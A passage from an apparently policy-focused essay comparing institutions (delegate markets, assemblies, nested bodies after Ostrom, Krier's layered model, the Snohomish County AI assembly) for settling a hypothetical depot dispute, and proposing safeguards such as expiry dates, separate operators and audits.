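The planner's mistakes can also be hard to undo. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) gives two British examples. A fraud-detection system at the welfare department flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and claimants had no real way to contest the result because the staff relied on the system too. In 2020, the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, then dropped the algorithm after a public outcry. Five households by a gate could not protest on that scale, so they would depend on a good appeals process.

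In a market of delegates, the flat offer fails because 20 households refuse it. Separate offers could satisfy everyone, but only if the households overstate their harm by no more than $900 on average. The impossibility results for bargaining suggest that self-interested delegates would overstate it by more. The market therefore protects the 20 households but probably prevents the deal.

An assembly might propose the fairer plan, in which everyone gets their harm plus $400. Each of the 80 would then receive $2,400 instead of $5,500. If the ballot offers both plans, the fairer one needs 51 votes, so at least 31 of the 80 must vote to give up $3,100 each. Neighbours who know each other could do this, and deliberation may help, but this design protects the minority only if part of the majority is generous.

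Delegated voting gives the same 80 to 20 result on the flat offer if the delegates vote as their backers would. It also makes the result easier to influence. If three residents hold 51 votes between them, the developer has to win over only those three, and could privately offer them something.

With nested bodies, the 5 households by the gate could form one group, the next 15 a second and the other 80 a third. The developer would need a majority in each. Suppose it offers $42,000 per household at the gate, $10,500 in the second group and $2,500 in the third. The payments total $567,500, the developer keeps $32,500, and everybody gains. Members of each group suffer about the same harm, so a flat payment works within the group and a majority is a fair guide to what the rest would accept.

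This takes the agreement of 53 parties, made up of 3 + 8 + 41 households and the developer. That is only one more than the 52 that a simple majority vote requires, but the 53 must include most of the people by the gate. The number of parties who must agree is a useful measure of concentrated control, though it doesn't show which parties they are.

The nested design also has drawbacks. Each group can still hold out for most of the surplus, although the developer faces three possible holdouts instead of a hundred. Somebody also has to draw the boundaries between groups. If the groups depend on distance from the gate, a night nurse at the far end of the street gets $2,500 for losing her sleep, and her 79 neighbours can outvote her. If households choose their own group, many will claim to live close to the gate to get more compensation.

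### Ostrom and overlapping authorities

The case for nested bodies owes most to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. These are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Many economists thought that users would ruin such a resource unless the state ran it or somebody owned it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed theirs for generations, some for centuries, and looked for what they had in common. She found eight principles:

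1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated violations.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
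7. Higher authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules.
8. In large systems, groups form part of larger groups, and each level handles matters of its own size.

One of her cases is the Raymond Basin, an underground water supply near Los Angeles. Cities and private companies pumped from it, and no single user could stop the water level from falling by pumping less. In 1937, the city of Pasadena took the other large users to court. The court asked a state agency to study the basin, and the agency found that the users were taking about a third more water each year than the basin could safely supply. All but one of them then agreed to cut their pumping in the same proportion. In 1944, the court made the agreement binding, even on the company that had refused, and appointed a watermaster to record how much everyone pumped.

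Several features of this case would help at the depot. An agency that owned no wells had measured the state of the basin, so the users didn't have to take each other's word for it. They worked out the terms themselves, but the court gave them a reason to settle and bound the one user that held out, so no single user could veto the agreement.

Political scientists call such an arrangement polycentric because it has many centres of decision, which work at different scales and partly overlap. In the basin, each city ran its own water supply, the users as a group agreed on the cuts, the state agency supplied the facts, and the court settled what was left. A bad decision in a polycentric system usually does less damage than one by a single planner, and places can copy what works elsewhere, as other Californian basins later did. The drawback is that keeping overlapping bodies informed takes a lot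 of communication, which AI could make much easier. AI could also make the variety among these bodies superficial if they all took their advice from the same model.

Ostrom's principles describe groups that lasted, and she was careful not to present them as a recipe. The depot also differs from her cases, in which fishers and water users all lose if the resource collapses and have to deal with each other for years. The developer loses nothing when a household can't sleep, and may sell the depot and leave. Cheap monitoring and dispute resolution would help the households hold the developer to its promises, but the households would first need a legal right to bargain with.

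### Law, provider and user

Krier also nests his institutions, which he compares to Russian dolls, but his layers govern what an AI delegate may do for its user. The outermost layer is the law, so a delegate may not help with fraud or hire a hitman. The next layer is the company that provides the delegate, which can set its own terms and, for example, refuse topics it thinks would harm its brand. Within those limits, the user can shape the delegate freely, and it should act as a loyal advocate.

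Krier expects competition to discipline the middle layer, because users will leave a company whose delegates serve them badly. That is plausible for users who notice the bad service and can take their profiles with them, but people in Anthropic's trading experiment did not notice that they had the weaker model. Only the outermost layer, the law, protects people from each other's delegates, for example when someone loses a deal because a neighbour's loyal delegate exaggerated. Their protection therefore depends heavily on what the law covers.

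Krier wants the state to guarantee contracts and basic rights, define property, and run the criminal courts. He would not let people's delegates decide some technical matters, such as nuclear safety procedures and monetary policy.

Catastrophic risks show the limits of bargaining most clearly. Krier imagines somebody discovering an easy way to make a nuclear weapon or a devastating pathogen. No payment would stop a person who wants to release a pathogen, because he is not looking for a deal.

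Prices also fail to restrain people who mean no harm. Suppose a laboratory with $50 million in assets plans an experiment that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the laboratory can lose no more than it owns, so even under full legal liability its expected cost is only $5,000, and it will go ahead if the experiment is worth more than that to it. The victims could not collect the rest afterwards, and nobody could get the consent of billions of people beforehand, so only an enforceable prohibition works among these tools.

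The state then needs inspectors and the authority to decide what counts as catastrophic, which is the sort of central power Krier wants to reduce elsewhere. A government could stretch the word to cover a factory or political movement it dislikes. A short list of forbidden activities, set by a legislature and open to challenge in court, would be safer than a general power to prevent disasters, although the government would respond more slowly to a danger nobody had foreseen.

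### Who starts with the right, and who can afford it

Bargaining has to start from a legal right, either to make noise or to have quiet. Under Coase's ideal conditions, which right the law grants affects only who pays, but in practice it can also determine what gets built.

A smaller depot that is worth $300,000 to the developer and does the same $510,000 of harm should not open. If the households have a right to quiet, it won't, because the developer cannot afford their consent. If the developer has a right to make noise, the households must pay more than $300,000 to keep the depot away. If each household can raise only half the value of its harm, because the rest would have to come out of rent or food, they have $255,000 between them and the depot opens. The harm is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on who holds the right at the start.

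Krier accepts this, and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash now. He also mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether a delegate should correct for this tendency. If a household wants $40,000 for its quiet nights but its delegate accepts $25,000 as the more rational price, the delegate has taken over the decision.

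He would start with the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and let democratic politics change them. This is predictable, and people have already bought houses and built factories relying on those rights. But it also preserves whatever was unfair in those decisions, and the people who benefited from them will have more money to spend on defending them.

Wealth also distorts the choice of location. Suppose a depot would disturb families' sleep equally in two neighbourhoods, but the poorer families would accept $3,000 in compensation and the richer ones $30,000. A developer who compares prices will always choose the poorer neighbourhood. Each deal is voluntary, and every family that signs may be glad of the money, but the depots all end up in the poorer half of the town.

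A town could respond by giving poorer families more money, which would raise the price they ask and leave the choice to them. It could ban the trade, which would spread the lorries more evenly but take away an option some families wanted. Or it could let everybody vote on where depots may go.

How the harm is distributed is a more practical test of what to vote on than Krier's category of community values. Votes work fairly well when a decision affects everyone to a similar degree, as a town-wide limit on night noise might, but prices work better when a few people bear most of the harm and money can compensate them. Under this test, the town would vote on whether to allow night depots at all and on the minimum protection for every resident, and the developer would bargain with the neighbours over the rest.

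Whoever sorts questions into these categories has a great deal of power. If the neighbourhood classes compensation as a matter for a vote, the 80 households gain and the 20 lose. A town should therefore settle the categories before anyone knows where the next depot will go.

Votes can also be designed to leave fewer people with nothing. Pournaras and colleagues report that fairer voting methods in the Swiss city of Aarau produced more winners, represented voters better and spread benefits more evenly across the city. Residents could use such methods to divide a fund for double glazing and noise barriers, but not to decide whether a depot opens, because that is a yes-or-no question.

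### What recent assemblies could decide

In spring 2026, an assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the nonprofit organiser, Civic Genius, sent letters to 15,000 random addresses, then drew a representative sample. The League reports 40 members at the start, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. Each member received $500. Human facilitators ran the discussions, so this was a test of the assembly format without an AI mediator.

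The members included a software engineer who used AI every day and a school specialist who was "very against AI". Recommendations needed 80 percent support to pass, and 35 passed. Among other things, the members asked that humans always make the final decisions and that staff disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments, got 79 percent, which is one vote short if 29 people voted.

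An assembly like this can find broad agreement among people who start with very different views, but it would not protect the households by the gate. Exactly 80 percent of the neighbourhood supports the flat offer of $5,500, so the offer would also pass under the Snohomish rule.

Random selection could exclude the most affected people. If 12 of the 100 households were drawn by lot, there would be a 52 percent chance that none of the five at the gate were chosen. An assembly drawn from a whole town would nearly always miss all five. The organisers could reserve seats for them or call them as witnesses, but only if somebody identified them beforehand.

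The agenda caused friction in Snohomish too. One member complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the report as an appendix. AI mediators should follow this precedent and let people attach proposals that the mediator left out.

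Deliberation of this quality takes more than 1,000 hours in total, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. At the $30 an hour used earlier for a household's time, 1,000 hours comes to $30,000, a third of what the depot is worth to everyone together. A county-wide policy can justify that cost. For a single depot, an AI mediator that did the job in a tenth of the time would help substantially by reducing the cost to about $3,000.

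The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly, and it recognised the results in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but they are not obliged to. The European Union's latest panel was also advisory. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states worked for three months on democratic life, including AI, and delivered 23 recommendations in November, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*.

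*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay Landemore (2026) wrote with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly to deal with the speed of AI development. The assembly would be independent of both governments and AI labs. The essay treats the AI race as a stag hunt, a game in which only mistrust prevents cooperation, as in the five firms' original race. So the players need inspection and a witness they all trust. Evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but randomly chosen citizens of many countries might.

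An assembly could help if mistrust is the main obstacle. If a lab or country would gain by racing alone, a trusted witness is not enough, and an assembly cannot punish anyone. It would still make it harder for governments to say that their citizens want the race.

AI could make assemblies cheaper by simulating the members, but this would defeat much of the purpose. In an essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such simulations for replacing citizens' participation with an algorithm's version of the citizens. In Snohomish, several members changed their minds over the three weekends, and even a simulation that predicted this would not have had their consent.

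### Public control of the AI itself

In all five designs, people depend on AI that somebody else built. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should have a say at every stage of building it. That includes deciding whether to use AI for the purpose at all, which data to train it on, how to settle disagreements between the people who label that data, and what the system should optimise. Most residents will have no view on a model's architecture, but they may well care how it affects privacy or energy use, and organisations with the right expertise could represent them.

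The paper's main idea is to treat a finished AI system as a voting rule, since it turns what many people want into one result. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have developed tests for voting rules, and an inspector could apply them to AI. One standard test is anonymity, which requires that the result not depend on who holds which opinion. The inspector could swap the names on two households' submissions to an AI mediator and run the mediator again. If the proposal changed, the mediator would be giving some people's words more weight.

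Such tests would give outsiders something definite to check, but people would still have to decide which tests matter most and how much weight each group should have. The households by the gate may deserve more than an equal say, in which case strict anonymity is the wrong requirement. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights. Someone would then have to choose the council, so their approach makes the choices visible but still requires a political decision.

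Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from the separation of powers in the American Constitution. They count advanced AI as a fourth holder of power beside the people, the state and firms, and want each to be able to check the others. Some of their checks are local. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and any authority given to AI would lapse unless renewed. Others are central, such as an oversight body that can demand documents, publicly owned AI, and a ban on AI decisions in matters such as criminal sentencing and asylum.

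The local veto is more workable than a household's veto over the depot, because a town that refuses an AI planning tool doesn't stop other towns from using it. The town therefore has little to gain by holding out for concessions.

Counting AI as a separate power is riskier. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say they are describing what AI does, not claiming it is a person. But residents who think of the mediator as an independent power may forget to ask who runs it, and the operator can change its behavior overnight. The proposal is also untested. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that committees could multiply while decisions stall, bringing back the transaction costs AI was supposed to remove.

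### Which safeguards are worth having

The law can make some **rights impossible to trade**, for example by banning lorries between midnight and five whatever the neighbours sign. If the ban costs the developer $60,000 but reduces the harm to each household by the gate by $20,000, the surplus grows from $90,000 to $130,000. If it reduces their harm by only $8,000 each, the surplus shrinks to $70,000, and the households cannot sell the right even though they would like to. The protection is most valuable to people with weak delegates or urgent debts, who might otherwise agree to harmful terms. It makes sense for a few basic interests, such as sleep and safety, but becomes expensive as the list grows.

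**Expiry dates.** With an expiry date, supporters of an AI planning tool must win a vote to keep it, so an evenly split council would lose the tool when a temporary contract ends but keep it under a permanent one. Expiry dates suit the authority given to planners, mediators and delegates. They don't suit the depot's own permit, which has to last if anyone is to build. Renewal can become a formality, so a council should have to see the tool's record of errors before it votes.

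**Separate operators.** If one company runs both the mediator and the households' delegates, it knows every household's true minimum and writes the offer they will vote on. It could sell the developer a plan that pays each household barely more than the harm it suffers. Separate companies make this harder if they have different owners and neither can read the other's records. They should also use different models.

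**Publicly funded delegates.** Krier proposes vouchers, modeled on Swedish school vouchers, so that poor people can also have a delegate. The vouchers would be generous for voting, legal representation and health care, but would not cover arguments about parking or lawn ornaments. He also considers giving everyone the same allowance of computing power to spend as they like, because a government that decides which uses are essential is acting as a planner again.

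Access alone may not be enough, because a rich developer can buy a stronger model and let it work for longer. Krier compares delegates to phones and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but this does not hold for delegates. A voucher should therefore cover a delegate about as good as the ones developers use. The household should choose the provider, since it may need the delegate to argue against the government that funds the voucher.

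**Outside audit.** The Snohomish assembly recommended a permanent oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. KNKX reports that one group of members wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 percent, while others preferred a limit closer to 5 percent. An auditor needs a large enough sample to tell these error rates apart. In a random check of 20 decisions, a system that is wrong 15 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of making at most one error, which is a rate of 5 percent or less. In a check of 100 decisions, its chance of making five or fewer errors is well under 1 percent.

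A system that was wrong only about the 5 households by the gate would have an error rate of exactly 5 percent and could meet either limit, so auditors should also report how large the errors are and who is affected.
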